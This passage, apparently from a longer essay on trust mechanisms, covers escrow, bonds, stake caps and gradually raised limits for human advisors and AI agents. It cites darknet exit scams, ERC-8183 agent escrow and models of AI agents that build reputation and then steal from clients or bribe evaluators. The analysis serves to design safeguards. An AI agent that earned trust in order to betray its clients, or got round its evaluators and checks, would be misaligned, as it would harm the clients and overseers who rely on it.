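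MIT Technology Review credits Alipay's escrow with easing buyers' fears and giving Alibaba a crucial early advantage over eBay. By October 2014 Alipay had more than 300 million registered users in China. *Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China* attributes Taobao's success instead to its free service and a built-in chat system that let buyers question sellers before paying. By 2007 Taobao had 83.9 per cent of the Chinese market for sales between consumers. The article relies on interviews with ten users and mentions Alipay only in passing. Escrow, free listings and chat may all have helped, and there was no version of Taobao without Alipay for comparison.

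Besides holding the money, Alibaba had to settle disputes. Taobao encouraged buyers and sellers to negotiate first, and Liu describes its later experiment with crowdsourced juries. Liu and Weingast (2018), in *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style*, argue that Taobao was creating a private legal system to enforce contracts and resolve disputes because the state's courts did these things poorly. Buyers could be fairly confident that Alibaba would not steal their payments, since it had a large and growing business to lose and the authorities could easily locate it.

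### Operators who take the money

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people buy drugs and other illegal goods with cryptocurrency. Buyers and sellers can't go to court, so the markets offer escrow, but the operators who hold the money are anonymous.

In April 2019 the operators of Wall Street Market, which had more than a million customer accounts, took about $11 million from escrow and users' accounts in what users call an exit scam, according to the US Department of Justice. Because escrow held everyone's payments in one place, the operators could steal them all at once, whereas without it each dishonest seller could have stolen only the payments sent to him.

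Sellers also got around escrow by asking buyers to release the payment before the goods arrived. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2013), a study of the first large darknet market, describes this practice, known as "finalizing early". Sellers had honest reasons to ask for it, because they needed cash and the price of bitcoin could fall while they waited. Buyers were more willing to agree when the seller had a good record. In April 2012 a highly rated Silk Road seller known as Tony76 held a big sale and asked for early release. His record persuaded buyers to agree, and he disappeared with their money.

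Multi-signature escrow makes it harder for a market's operator to steal. The buyer, the seller and the operator each hold a digital key, and moving the money takes any two of the three keys. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller sign together. If they disagree, the operator signs with whichever of them he thinks is right. The operator can't empty the escrow account alone, and if he vanishes, the buyer and seller can still complete the sale.

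Multi-signature escrow still needs somebody to judge disputes, and that person can steal by siding with a dishonest seller and sharing the proceeds, or by posing as a seller himself. But he has to do this one sale at a time, and each theft leaves a buyer complaining. Multi-signature escrow also doesn't help a buyer who releases the money early.

### Holding back an advisor's pay

The buyer of a camera can check it in a few minutes, but a client may wait years to learn whether advice was good, and even then may not be able to tell bad advice from bad luck.

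Putting the advisor's fee in escrow usually achieves little, because the fee is small compared with what he could steal. If the accountant were due $10,000 for recommending an investment, he would give it up for the $500,000 he could take from the warehouse money. It would be more useful to place the $1 million with an independent custodian, who pays it out only in exchange for a property in the firm's name. The accountant could then no longer divert half of it. He might still take a secret commission from the property's seller, but at 5 per cent that would bring him only $50,000, well below the $160,000 he expects to lose by cheating. The custodian protects the firm from theft, but not from paying too much for a poor property.

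Clients and employers can also make pay depend on what they learn later. With deferred pay, the advisor receives part of the money years later if nothing has gone wrong. With a clawback, he receives it now and must return it if misconduct comes to light. From January 2015, for example, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. A clawback is harder to enforce than deferred pay because the money may already be gone.

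Both work only if the harm appears before the deadline. Suppose the accountant's property company keeps half of the firm's $1 million and uses the other half to pay the firm $60,000 a year in supposed rent, which it can do for eight years. The accountant has put the $425,000 bond calculated earlier into escrow for one year. After that year, the firm has received its rent, sees nothing wrong, and releases the bond.

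That bond was large enough when he had an 80 per cent chance of losing it. If the fraud has only a 5 per cent chance of being discovered within the year, the bond adds $21,250 to his expected loss. The damage to his reputation adds $160,000, assuming the fraud still has an 80 per cent chance of being discovered eventually. His total expected loss is then $181,250, well below the $500,000 he would gain. A one-year bond would have to be $6.8 million to deter him. It would be far cheaper to hold the original bond for longer.

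*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes an escrow arrangement for AI agents that has the same weakness. The agent puts a bond into escrow before it starts, and the client can challenge the work within a fixed period by posting a matching bond. Errors found after that period lower the agent's reputation score but cost it no money, so an operator who plans to abandon the agent's name has little to fear from them.

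A fee that depends on results can be abused in another way, because it rewards luck. Suppose an advisor gets 20 per cent of any gain and bears none of the losses. If he puts the client's $1 million into a bet that is equally likely to make or lose $200,000, he earns an average of $20,000 without any skill, and the client loses an average of $20,000 because of the fee.

A longer escrow period offers limited protection. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, showed that unskilled fund managers can imitate skilled ones, and that postponing bonuses or adding clawbacks does not eliminate the problem. If a strategy beats the market every year until it collapses, and has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each year, about 59 per cent of the managers who use it will get through five years without a collapse and collect a five-year deferred bonus in full.

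### Checking advice before acting on it

A client can also delay acting on advice until someone else has reviewed it. The family firm could have done this with the accountant's recommendation. The reviewer would only have needed to check who owned the property company, not predict property prices, and the ownership information was available years before any loss would appear.

The reviewer doesn't have to catch every crooked recommendation either. If she catches one before the firm invests, the accountant gains nothing and loses his reputation, which is worth $200,000 to him. If she misses it, he gains $500,000 but still has an 80 per cent chance of being caught later. On these figures, he does better by being honest if she catches at least 63 per cent of crooked recommendations. The firm then needs no bond, and the review may also catch honest mistakes.

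A review takes time and money, and some decisions can't wait. The client should choose the reviewer, since an advisor would have an incentive to suggest a friend. A reviewer will also struggle to catch an advisor who recommends the second-best of several respectable investments because it pays him more.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that operators can build this kind of pause into an AI agent's software, so that the agent stops at a checkpoint until someone approves its next action. They also note that agents do well at programming partly because other programs can test the results quickly. Agents struggle most in areas such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the work, and long-term planning, where there is no correct answer to check against and early errors compound. Clients would therefore most need a reviewer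 where reviewing is slow and expensive.

### Escrow between AI agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a standard form of escrow for jobs that AI agents do for one another on the Ethereum blockchain. A client creates a job, names a provider to do it and an evaluator to judge it, and sets a deadline. After agreeing on a price, the client locks the payment in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

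The client can't withdraw the payment once the job has begun, and the provider can't collect it without approval. The money is held by a program instead of an operator who could run off with it. But the sample code that accompanies the draft lets an administrator replace the program, so anyone using that version has to trust the administrator.

The draft also shows the limits of escrowing only a fee. In one example, a client hires an agent to exchange one currency for another. The contract holds the agent's fee but gives the agent the money to be exchanged. The agent must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. If it disappears with the client's money instead, the contract refunds only the fee.

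Everything else depends on the evaluator. The client may take that role, but could then reject good work and avoid paying for it. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious third-party evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and the standard provides no appeal. For valuable jobs, they suggest relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring it to post a bond. The client then has to decide whether the evaluator, rather than the provider, can be trusted, perhaps by consulting the same ratings that Xiong and colleagues found easy to manipulate. The Agentic Risk Standard in *Quantifying Trust* (2026) also holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the evidence.

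In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the ERC-8183 escrow with jobs that required computing a document's digital fingerprint, which has one exact answer. When the evaluator's approval was enough to release payment, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of the 16 right ones. A program that checked the answers stopped all payments for wrong answers, but half of the right answers still went unpaid. When the provider could run the checking program itself, the escrow paid for all 16 right answers. The researchers constructed these cases, so the counts show what the escrow allows, not how often agents get cheated.

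Most advice has no exact answer for a program to check. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer who had been running a similar system since December 2025 wrote that the real complexity was in the evaluator, especially for research and analysis.

Sun and colleagues also had AI models evaluate 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 were good enough to pay for and 72 were not. The smallest Qwen3.5 model approved 57 of the 72 poor answers. A larger version approved 19 of them, but failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. These were mostly small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. The escrow followed every verdict the researchers passed to it, whether right or wrong.

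Another developer in the discussion called a single AI evaluator a single point of failure and recommended using at least three models. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues paired the larger Qwen model with Google's Gemma and required both to approve. Of the poor answers that both models scored, Qwen approved 17, and Gemma rejected none of them. Adding a third model and paying on a majority vote raised the number of poor answers approved from 17 to 34. Requiring all three to agree reduced it to 13 but left more good answers unapproved.

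The same paper gives a formula for how little extra evaluators add when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ, then n evaluators are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

A provider might also bribe the evaluator. An evaluator without a bond has only its future work to lose, so a bribe worth slightly more than that work is enough. If the evaluator has a new name, the bribe needed could be almost nothing, however much money is in escrow. Sun and colleagues calculate that if a payment needs t approvals, and an evaluator has a chance q of losing its bond for a false approval, each bond must exceed the provider's gain divided by t times q. For a $10,000 gain, two approvals and a one-in-four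 chance of losing the bond, each bond must be more than $20,000. When the provider is selling advice, there may be no evidence that could prove an approval false. In that case q is close to zero, and no affordable bond would keep the evaluator honest.

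## How does a limit on stakes change the plan to earn trust and then betray it?

A stake cap needs no judge and no money from the advisor, because the client just entrusts him with less. Even a low cap may leave betrayal profitable, because smaller transactions also bring smaller fees. If every transaction shrinks by the same proportion, what the advisor could gain by cheating and what he could lose shrink together, so his incentive stays the same.

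### Why smaller stakes can leave the incentive unchanged

Suppose an advisor handles one job per period. Each job has stakes s, and he charges a fee of f times s. The discount factor δ is what a dollar due next period is worth to him today. It is below 1 because he would rather have the money now, and because the business might end before he is paid. His future fees are worth

V = δfs + δ²fs + δ³fs + … = δfs/(1 − δ)

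If he has posted no bond, the no-betrayal condition becomes

pδfs/(1 − δ) ≥ gs

and s cancels out. His honesty depends on the fee rate, his patience, the chance of a penalty and the share he can keep, but not on the size of the jobs.

If an advisor takes $1,000 jobs for a 5 per cent fee, has a δ of 0.95 and is certain to be caught if he cheats, then V, the value of the future fees he would lose by cheating, is $950. If cheating on a job brings him 60 per cent of the stakes, net of the fee he gives up, he would gain $600, so he does better by staying honest. The same is true of $100 jobs, where he would gain $60 and lose $95, and of $1 million jobs, where he would gain $600,000 and lose $950,000. A less patient advisor, with a δ of 0.9, would cheat on a $1,000 job because he would lose only $450 in future fees. Cutting his jobs to $10 would not stop him, since he would still gain $6 and lose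 $4.50.

Some designers consider it a strength that V grows with volume. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026) describes a blockchain whose validators, the operators who check and record transactions, earn more when it is busier and when their own reputations are better. The paper argues that the future income a validator would lose can far exceed the gain from one offence. That is plausible if something other than traffic limits the gain. But an advisor who handles clients' money can steal more as his business grows, so a larger V does not necessarily make him safer for them.

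### What a cap does achieve

A cap limits the client's loss no matter what the advisor's motives are. The impatient advisor cheats on a $10 job as readily as on a $1,000 one, but the client loses at most $10 and knows not to hire him again. The cap has to apply to what the client could lose, which may be far more than the price of the transaction. A trader who sells an option for $500 may commit the client to paying out many times that sum.

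A cap also removes unusually large opportunities to cheat. With average stakes of $1,000 and a V of $950, the patient advisor gains by cheating on any job above $950/0.6, or about $1,583. If clients caught only half of all betrayals, the threshold would fall to $792, which is below the average stakes.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market in which some sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. They competed with equal numbers of honest sellers and of sellers who cheated at random. Buyers always reported truthfully. Under four of the five trust systems tested, the sellers who cheated only on large sales earned between 26 and 125 per cent more than honest sellers.

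The fifth system, Basic Trunits, was the only one with a cap. A seller needed trust units in proportion to the value of a sale. The market held those units until the buyer reported back, and the seller lost them if he had cheated. Under this system, the same strategy earned 35 per cent of what honest sellers made.

The cap may have to be lower than $1,583, because capping stakes also reduces V. Suppose nine in ten of the advisor's jobs have stakes of $500 and the tenth has stakes of $5,500, for an average of $1,000. He would cheat on the large job, gaining $3,300 and losing $950. If the client capped that job at $1,583, the advisor's average fee would fall, reducing V from $950 to about $578, but he would still gain $950 by cheating on it. The cap has to be about $846, where his gain and his loss are both about $508.

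A cap works best alongside a penalty that does not shrink with the stakes. If the patient advisor in the first example posts a $3,000 bond, he loses $3,950 by cheating, and only a job above about $6,583 would tempt him. Even the impatient advisor, whom no cap alone could restrain, will stay honest if he posts $300 and every job is $2,000 or less. A fixed cost of starting again under a new name can serve the same purpose as a bond.

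### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

In practice, clients bring more business to an advisor with a good record, so the stakes rise as its reputation improves. Gatta and colleagues work out when this makes an AI agent more likely to betray its clients. Their model gives an agent two scores between 0 and 1, one for how good its ratings are and one for how much evidence supports them. In their numerical examples, the agent's volume of business, as a share of the maximum, is the square root of the product of the two scores.

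Each period the agent either serves honestly for a fee or steals part of the volume. If it steals, it pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again as a newcomer with little business. The temptation function is the value of stealing now, including later earnings, minus the value of staying honest, and the agent steals when this difference is positive.

The calculation is simplest in what Gatta and colleagues call the zero-update limit, where the scores stay fixed unless the agent steals. Write v for the volume, θ for the share of it that the agent can steal, R for the re-entry cost and N for the value today of a newcomer's future business. (The paper writes β for the discount factor δ.) With no bond,

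temptation = θv − R + N − fv/(1 − δ)

The last term is the present value of earning fees on volume v forever, starting today. Temptation therefore grows with reputation when θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), that is, when stealing a dollar of volume once is worth more than earning fees on it forever.

The paper's baseline values are a θ of 70 per cent, a fee of 6 per cent and a re-entry cost of 5 per cent of the maximum volume. With a δ of 0.9, the fees on a dollar of volume are worth 60 cents, and stealing it brings 70 cents. Suppose the maximum volume is $1 million a period and a newcomer's volume is $10,000. At full volume, honesty is worth $600,000 and stealing is worth $655,400, which is the $700,000 stolen, minus $50,000 to re-enter, plus $5,400 from doing business as a newcomer. At a volume of $300,000, honesty is worth more than stealing, $180,000 compared with $165,400.

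The two are equal at about $446,000, or 0.446 of the maximum. An agent with a rating score of 0.9 would pass that point when its evidence score reached only about 0.22. If clients capped the agent's volume below $446,000, it would stay honest however good its reputation became.

This result depends on the fixed cost of re-entry. The agent gains 10 cents more from each dollar of volume by stealing it than by serving it. Stealing also costs the agent $44,600, which is the re-entry cost minus the value of the newcomer's business. Stealing is therefore more profitable only when volume exceeds $446,000. The next table gives this threshold for other re-entry costs and for bonds set as a share of volume.

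| Re-entry cost | Bond, as a share of volume | Stealing pays when volume is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 |
| $25,000 | None | $196,000 |
| $50,000 | None | $446,000 |
| $100,000 | None | $946,000 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $688,000 |
| $50,000 | 8% | Never, up to the $1 million maximum |

If re-entry is free, this agent steals at any volume, so no cap can keep it honest. Basic Trunits had a similar weakness in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market because it gave every new seller some initial trust units. A cheat could use them up, abandon the account and open another. Sellers who did this made almost three times as much as honest ones.

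The bond sizes in the table are based on the assumption that tying up money costs the agent 3 per cent of the bond each period. A bond of 8 per cent is enough, even though the agent can steal 70 per cent, because without a bond the agent gains only $55,400 more from stealing at full volume than from staying honest. With the bond, an agent who steals forfeits $80,000, while an honest agent bears a cost of $24,000 in today's terms for holding the bond for ever. The bond therefore shifts the comparison in favour of honesty by about $56,000.

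If the carrying cost were higher than 1 − δ, an honest agent would pay more to hold the bond forever than a thief would lose by forfeiting it. A larger bond could then make theft more tempting at high volumes. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the zero-update limit, a larger bond would still never turn an honest agent into a thief, as long as the carrying cost, as a percentage of the bond, stays below the fee rate. But a larger bond also makes honest business less profitable, so the agent puts less effort into the quality of its work. They therefore recommend setting the bond no higher than necessary to prevent theft.

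A cap can lead a more patient agent to steal, because it lowers the value of the agent's good name without lowering the value of cheating later under new names. Suppose δ is 0.95 and re-entry is free, so the agent could go on stealing $7,000 a period under one new name after another, which is worth $133,000 today. At a volume of $300,000, the agent's honest fees are worth $360,000 and stealing is worth $343,000, so it stays honest. A cap of $200,000 would reduce the value of the fees to $240,000 but that of stealing only to $273,000, so the agent would steal.

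Gatta and colleagues chose the baseline values to illustrate the model, and modest changes to them can reverse the results. At those values, temptation grows with reputation only if δ is below about 0.914. The formula is also reliable only when reputations change slowly. When they solved the full model by computer, the threshold almost matched the formula if scores moved a thousandth of the way towards their new values each period. If scores moved a tenth of the way or more, the threshold diverged from the formula, and in places temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. An agent that can rebuild its reputation quickly has less to lose than the formula assumes, so a cap based on the formula could be too high.

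### An advisor who wants one large prize

Some advisors don't care about fees. Suppose a man takes a post because he expects to control $1 million after 60 more jobs and plans to steal 60 per cent of it. He stays honest in the meantime to protect that opportunity. With a δ of 0.95 per job, the planned theft is worth about $27,600 to him today. He will therefore ignore any chance to steal from stakes below about $46,000, and his record will be perfect until he gets the million. He is like the enemy in Sobel's model, who helps the client until betrayal is more profitable.

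A permanent cap of $1,000 removes the large payoff an enemy could get by earning trust first. He can now steal $600 at once or do 60 jobs that bring him nothing he values. If small sums interest him at all, he steals, and the client loses at most $1,000 instead of $1 million. The cap also makes a record more informative, because a hundred good results are good evidence of a friend if an enemy would have cheated on the first job, but weak evidence if an enemy had a reason to wait.

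If a cap keeps the sums too small to interest someone who plans a betrayal, he may leave, or he may keep working harmlessly and build a record that doesn't show whether he is loyal. He will also keep waiting if he expects the client to raise the cap as his record grows, because the cap then only postpones the prize.

A bond is less dependable than a cap against an advisor who plans to earn trust and then betray it. A $3,000 bond is trivial beside a $600,000 theft, and someone who wants revenge or a secret document may not care about money. The client can't set the right bond without some idea of what the advisor wants, but a cap limits the loss even if the client guesses wrong.

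Many small stakes can add up to one large prize. Evolution was the largest darknet market and was known for stability and professionalism when its operators took it offline with the money that buyers and sellers kept there, according to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021). Traders also lost access to their escrow accounts. Judging by forum posts, they took two or three days to start noticing the theft. A cap on each purchase would have protected an individual buyer who kept little money on the site, but the operators could still have taken everyone's money at once. Users would have needed a limit on the total the operators held to keep the prize small.

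### Splitting one betrayal into many

An advisor can also collect a large prize by cheating on many small jobs before anyone notices. Suppose the patient advisor with $1,000 jobs and no bond can do a second job before his client discovers that he cheated on the first. If he cheats on both, he gains $600 now and another $600 next period, which together are worth $1,170 today. The future fees he loses are worth about $900, so he cheats, although he would stay honest if the first betrayal ended the relationship. Smaller jobs don't change this, since with $100 jobs he would gain $117 and lose about $90.

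A fixed bond changes the result, and a cap then lets the same bond deter cheating over more jobs. A $3,000 bond keeps him honest if he can cheat on up to five $1,000 jobs before the client notices, but not if he can cheat on six. If the jobs are capped at $250, the same bond keeps him honest for up to fourteen.

The client could instead limit total exposure by refusing to start a new job until he has checked the last one. This prevents the second theft, but it also halves the advisor's business. With only one $1,000 job every two periods, the advisor's future fees are worth $463, less than the $600 he would gain by cheating once. He would also need to post a bond, and $200 would be enough.

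In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller analysed a cheat who exploits the time it takes for news to spread. They proved that, if old ratings count as much as new ones, his best plan is to behave well, wait for his reputation to spread, and then cheat as often as possible until people refuse to deal with him. They also proved that he never benefits when users share news faster, so shortening the delay can protect clients without reducing anyone's honest business. Sirur and Muller knew of no well-reported case, but Tony76's sale on Silk Road seems to fit, since many buyers had paid him before the first could complain.

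In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers waited 14 days to learn whether a seller had cheated them. Some sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then opened new accounts. They made more than honest sellers under three of the five systems, though under Basic Trunits the difference was only about 1 per cent. They did not make more under the other two, apparently because buyers had already found sellers they trusted and preferred them to newcomers.

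A limit on each transaction therefore needs a limit on the total as well. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) caps the total penalties on all the contracts an AI agent holds at once. For AI agents that trade options, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) recommends maximum losses per trade and per day, enforced by software that the agent can't rewrite. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested AI agents that control digital wallets. He found that series of 20 to 30 small losses passed every check on single transactions, and only a $5,000 limit on the total contained them.

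A limit on stakes should cap the total at risk over at least the time it takes to discover a betrayal. If a client needs two weeks to notice a theft, a limit of $1,000 a day allows a loss of $14,000.

A cap on stakes does not prevent betrayals so small that the client may never notice them, because the advisor doesn't need a large job to carry them out. Suppose he takes an extra $10 from each $1,000 job, with a 0.5 per cent chance of discovery each time. Even if discovery cost him all his future business, including the money he would go on skimming, his expected loss would be less than $6 a job. After 100 jobs he has taken $1,000, and there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody has found out.

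Advice is particularly open to this kind of theft, because even honest advice is sometimes wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors whose own information is unreliable, and shows that a dishonest advisor can mislead investors repeatedly without their ever becoming certain that he is dishonest. He can also rebuild trust between betrayals, like the con-man described by Salehi-Abari and White (2010), who cooperates until people trust him again, abuses the trust, and repeats the cycle.

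One advantage of a limit on total losses over a bond is that the client can stop trading once losses reach a set amount, without proving that anyone cheated. But a run of bad luck for an honest advisor will also trigger the limit. The limit also misses a thief who takes a little from each year's gains, because the client's account still grows.

A limit on the total works only if it covers everything one person controls. When Kerr and Cohen let cheats run several schemes at once through separate accounts, the cheats made almost six times as much as honest sellers under Basic Trunits, the system that had done best against sellers who cheated only on large sales. Each account stayed within its own limit, but nothing limited their combined total. The same problem arises when many clients rely on copies of a single AI.

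## When is it safe to raise the limit?

A client who never raises the limit avoids a large betrayal, but can never use even the best advisor for a large decision. Most clients therefore trust an advisor with more as his record grows. They can do this without knowing his motives as long as the limit stays below the point where he would gain more by cheating than by staying honest. Above that point they need some reason to think he is a friend. Good conduct on small jobs may not supply it, because an enemy also has little reason to cheat while the limit is low. If he cheats on a $1,000 job, he takes a few hundred dollars and gives up the $1 million job that might have followed.

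### Schelling's small steps

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps. In his example, two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, because the other could then keep his million. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither ever risks more than $10,000, and each has a reason to keep paying because the other will stop if he doesn't.

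The steps have to stay small to the end. If ten payments of $10,000 led up to one of $900,000, the person due to pay second could make all the small payments, then keep the $900,000 without paying in return. Schelling also advised negotiators to settle some minor issues for practice before a major one, but this advice has the same weakness. Practice shows that the other side understands the value of trust, but an enemy would understand it too and could still break the major agreement.

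The family firm could have invested its warehouse money in twenty instalments of $50,000, checking where each had gone before sending the next. The accountant could then have kept only $25,000. But an operation or a merger can't be split into instalments, so the client has to raise the limit or find someone else.

### How fast can the limit rise?

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. A good partner gains more from lasting cooperation than from one betrayal, while a bad partner gains more from the betrayal and so will betray sooner or later. Hua and Watson (2022) explain in *Starting small in project choice* that two good partners can always build lasting cooperation if they start small, however pessimistic they are about each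 other. But if the stakes rise too quickly, a bad partner will wait to betray until they are higher.

An example with two jobs shows when a client raises the limit too quickly. The client gives an advisor a $1,000 job and offers a second, final job only if the first goes well. The advisor may be a friend, who serves well on both jobs, or an enemy, who earns 5 per cent of the stakes by serving honestly and 65 per cent by cheating. To the enemy, a dollar from the second job is worth 90 cents today.

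If the second job is also worth $1,000, the enemy can take $650 now, or earn $50 now and take $650 later, which together are worth $635 today. He therefore cheats on the first job. Only a friend completes that job honestly, so the client can trust anyone who does.

If the second job is worth $10,000, waiting is worth $5,900 to the enemy. He serves well on the first job, as a friend would, and the client begins the second knowing no more than it did at the start. The enemy is indifferent when the second job is worth about $1,026. In general, he cheats now if

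next stakes ÷ present stakes ≤ (x − f)/(δx)

where x is the share he gets by cheating, f is the fee rate and δ is the discount factor. Hua and Watson's model gives the same ratio for successive periods of a longer relationship.

The limit in this example can rise by only 2.6 per cent per job. A limit that starts at $1,000 would take 273 jobs to reach $1 million, or almost 23 years at one job a month. Starting at $100,000 would cut that to 91 jobs, but an enemy would take $65,000 on the first job.

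The more patient someone is, the more slowly the limit can safely rise. The man who wanted one large prize and cared nothing for fees valued a dollar from the next job at 95 cents, so the limit could rise by 5.3 per cent per job without giving him a reason to wait. If he valued it at 99.9 cents, the limit could rise by only 0.1 per cent. If he didn't mind waiting at all, any rise would give him a reason to wait.

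### When some enemies are greedier than others

A client rarely knows how much a disloyal advisor could gain by betrayal. Hua and Watson model this with a continuous range of types, from advisors who would gain little to those who would gain a great deal. The client sets the stakes in each period and is uncertain only about the advisor's motives. The advisors with the most to gain betray first, because the fees they could earn while waiting matter least to them.

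The table applies their ratio to the advisor in the example, with the same fee and δ of 0.9. An advisor who could get at most 50 per cent by cheating does at least as well by serving honestly permanently.

| Share he gets by cheating | Fastest rise per job that gives him no reason to wait | Jobs needed to go from $1,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6% | 128 |
| 80% | 4.2% | 170 |
| 65% | 2.6% | 273 |
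| 55% | 1.0% | 688 |

As the greedier enemies reveal themselves, those who remain are harder to tempt into an early betrayal, so each percentage increase in the limit has to be smaller than the last. A client who starts with a cautious limit and then raises it by larger percentages as good results accumulate is doing the opposite.

### Will the client keep to its own schedule?

A slow schedule can fail if it exposes enemies too early. Suppose it leads every enemy to cheat on the first job. An advisor who serves well on that job has then proved that he is a friend, so the client has no reason to keep him on small jobs for years and would rather give him the $1 million job next week. But an enemy who foresees this will serve well on the first job too, so good service will no longer prove that an advisor is a friend.

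Hua and Watson give an example in which the stakes take 30 periods to reach their maximum and all the enemies betray in the first period, so by the second the client wants to jump to the maximum. In another example, the enemies all wait until period 30, and just before they strike the client would rather stall by repeating period 29. In both cases, the client would abandon the plan if free to change it.

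With that freedom, the client can expect enemies to drop out gradually. When periods are short, Hua and Watson find only one path that the client would never want to change. The stakes rise steadily, a few more enemies betray at each level, and the stakes reach their maximum when no enemies are left. Their equations also give the starting point:

starting stakes ÷ maximum stakes = q^(1 + rc)

Here q is the chance that the advisor is a friend, r is the yearly discount rate, and c is the client's loss from a betrayal, measured in years of the benefit it gets from honest service. Suppose q is one in three, r is 10 per cent, honest advice is worth 5 per cent of the stakes a year to the client, and the client would lose half the stakes in a betrayal. Then c is 10, and the client should start at a ninth of the maximum, or about $111,000 if the maximum is $1 million. If the client would lose all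 of the stakes, c is 20 and the client should start at about $37,000.

The wait can be very long. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, where the client loses only a year's benefit if betrayed, the stakes start at 30 per cent of the maximum and take about 83 years to reach it. The rise has to be this slow because some of the enemies gain barely more from a betrayal than from serving honestly for ever, and a faster rise would give them a reason to delay betrayal. The client's expected gain on this path is no greater than if it kept the starting limit for ever with an advisor who never betrayed it, because the benefit of higher stakes later only makes up for the betrayals.

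A client does better if it can commit in advance. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the best outcomes two partners could reach, unlike in the outcome he had found with renegotiation. But Hua and Watson note that a client who loses little from a betrayal may prefer enemies to serve honestly for as long as possible, as with the board that did better by not knowing it had hired an enemy. A client who would lose a lot wants enemies to reveal themselves at the start.

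A client in that position should fix the schedule in advance and give its managers no power to speed it up for advisors who do well. The rule is hard to keep because by then most of the advisors it holds back are good, and a rival client may offer them larger jobs.

Hua and Watson suggest that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in stages, behave roughly as the model predicts. Under the model, an investor should start with a smaller investment and wait longer before a public offering when the company is far away or its technology is hard to understand, and two studies they cite are consistent with this. But investors also fund companies in stages to find out whether the product works, which has nothing to do with the founder's honesty.

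### What people do when the stakes rise

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested starting small with 110 students in five sessions of 22. Each student played 20 games on a computer, with a new anonymous partner every time. Each game was a prisoners' dilemma played twice. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. Taking always earned a player more than giving, but two players who both gave did better than two who both took.

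Each player could take a total of 10 points over the two rounds, and the computer split the stakes between the rounds at random. If it put 60 per cent of the stakes in the second round, for example, a player could either take 4 points or give 12 in the first round, and either take 6 or give 18 in the second. The pair earned a total of 20 points if both always took, and 60 if both always gave.

| Share of the stakes in round two | Players who gave in round one | Players who gave in round two | Average joint earnings |
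|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 points |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned most when 60 per cent of the stakes were in the second round, and a curve fitted to all the results peaked at 65 per cent. Moving stakes from the first round to the second meant that giving in the first round cost less, and players had more reason to win their partner's trust. Up to a point, the extra cooperation in the first round outweighed the extra betrayal in the second.

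Beyond that point, the first round stopped being a useful test. When that round held only 10 per cent of the stakes, a player gave up one point by giving and could hope to receive 27 in the second round. More than three-quarters of players gave in the first round, including most of those who went on to take in the second. According to *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an opening round with too little at stake becomes cheap talk. Similarly, a client who tries an advisor on trivial jobs before a huge one learns little about whether the advisor can be trusted with it.

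Even the better splits did not make the second round safe. A client who saw one good result and expected another would usually have been disappointed. In games with something at stake in both rounds, both players gave in the first round 232 times. In the second round of those games, both gave again in 26, one took in 79 and both took in 127. Players gave in the second round 28 per cent of the time after both had given in the first, compared with 19 per cent after both had taken. That gap probably understates how much could be learned from the first round, because both players were most likely to give in it when the second-round stakes were large and taking was tempting.

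In the best split, second-round stakes are also one and a half to two times as large as first-round stakes, a far bigger increase than the 2.6 per cent that would expose the enemy in the earlier example. This split raised earnings because many people are neither friends nor enemies in the strict sense. In Andreoni and Samuelson's model, many people cooperate if they think their partner probably will. Small opening stakes let such people find one another, but are much less useful against someone who has planned the betrayal from the start.

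Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson later let 66 more students choose the split themselves. Each player in a pair proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two. *Building rational cooperation on their own*, the published version of the study, reports that most students began by putting more of the stakes in the first round. In the 20-game sessions, the share who put more in the second round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In a 40-game session, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. Joint earnings were again highest when about 60 per cent to two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round.

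Players who chose a fairly even split earned about 19 per cent more in the last ten games than players to whom the computer assigned one. Cooperative people may have been more likely to propose an even split, or their partners may have taken the proposal as a sign of good intentions. A client might likewise be wary of an advisor who presses for a large job early on, but a hostile advisor who knows this will ask for a small job.

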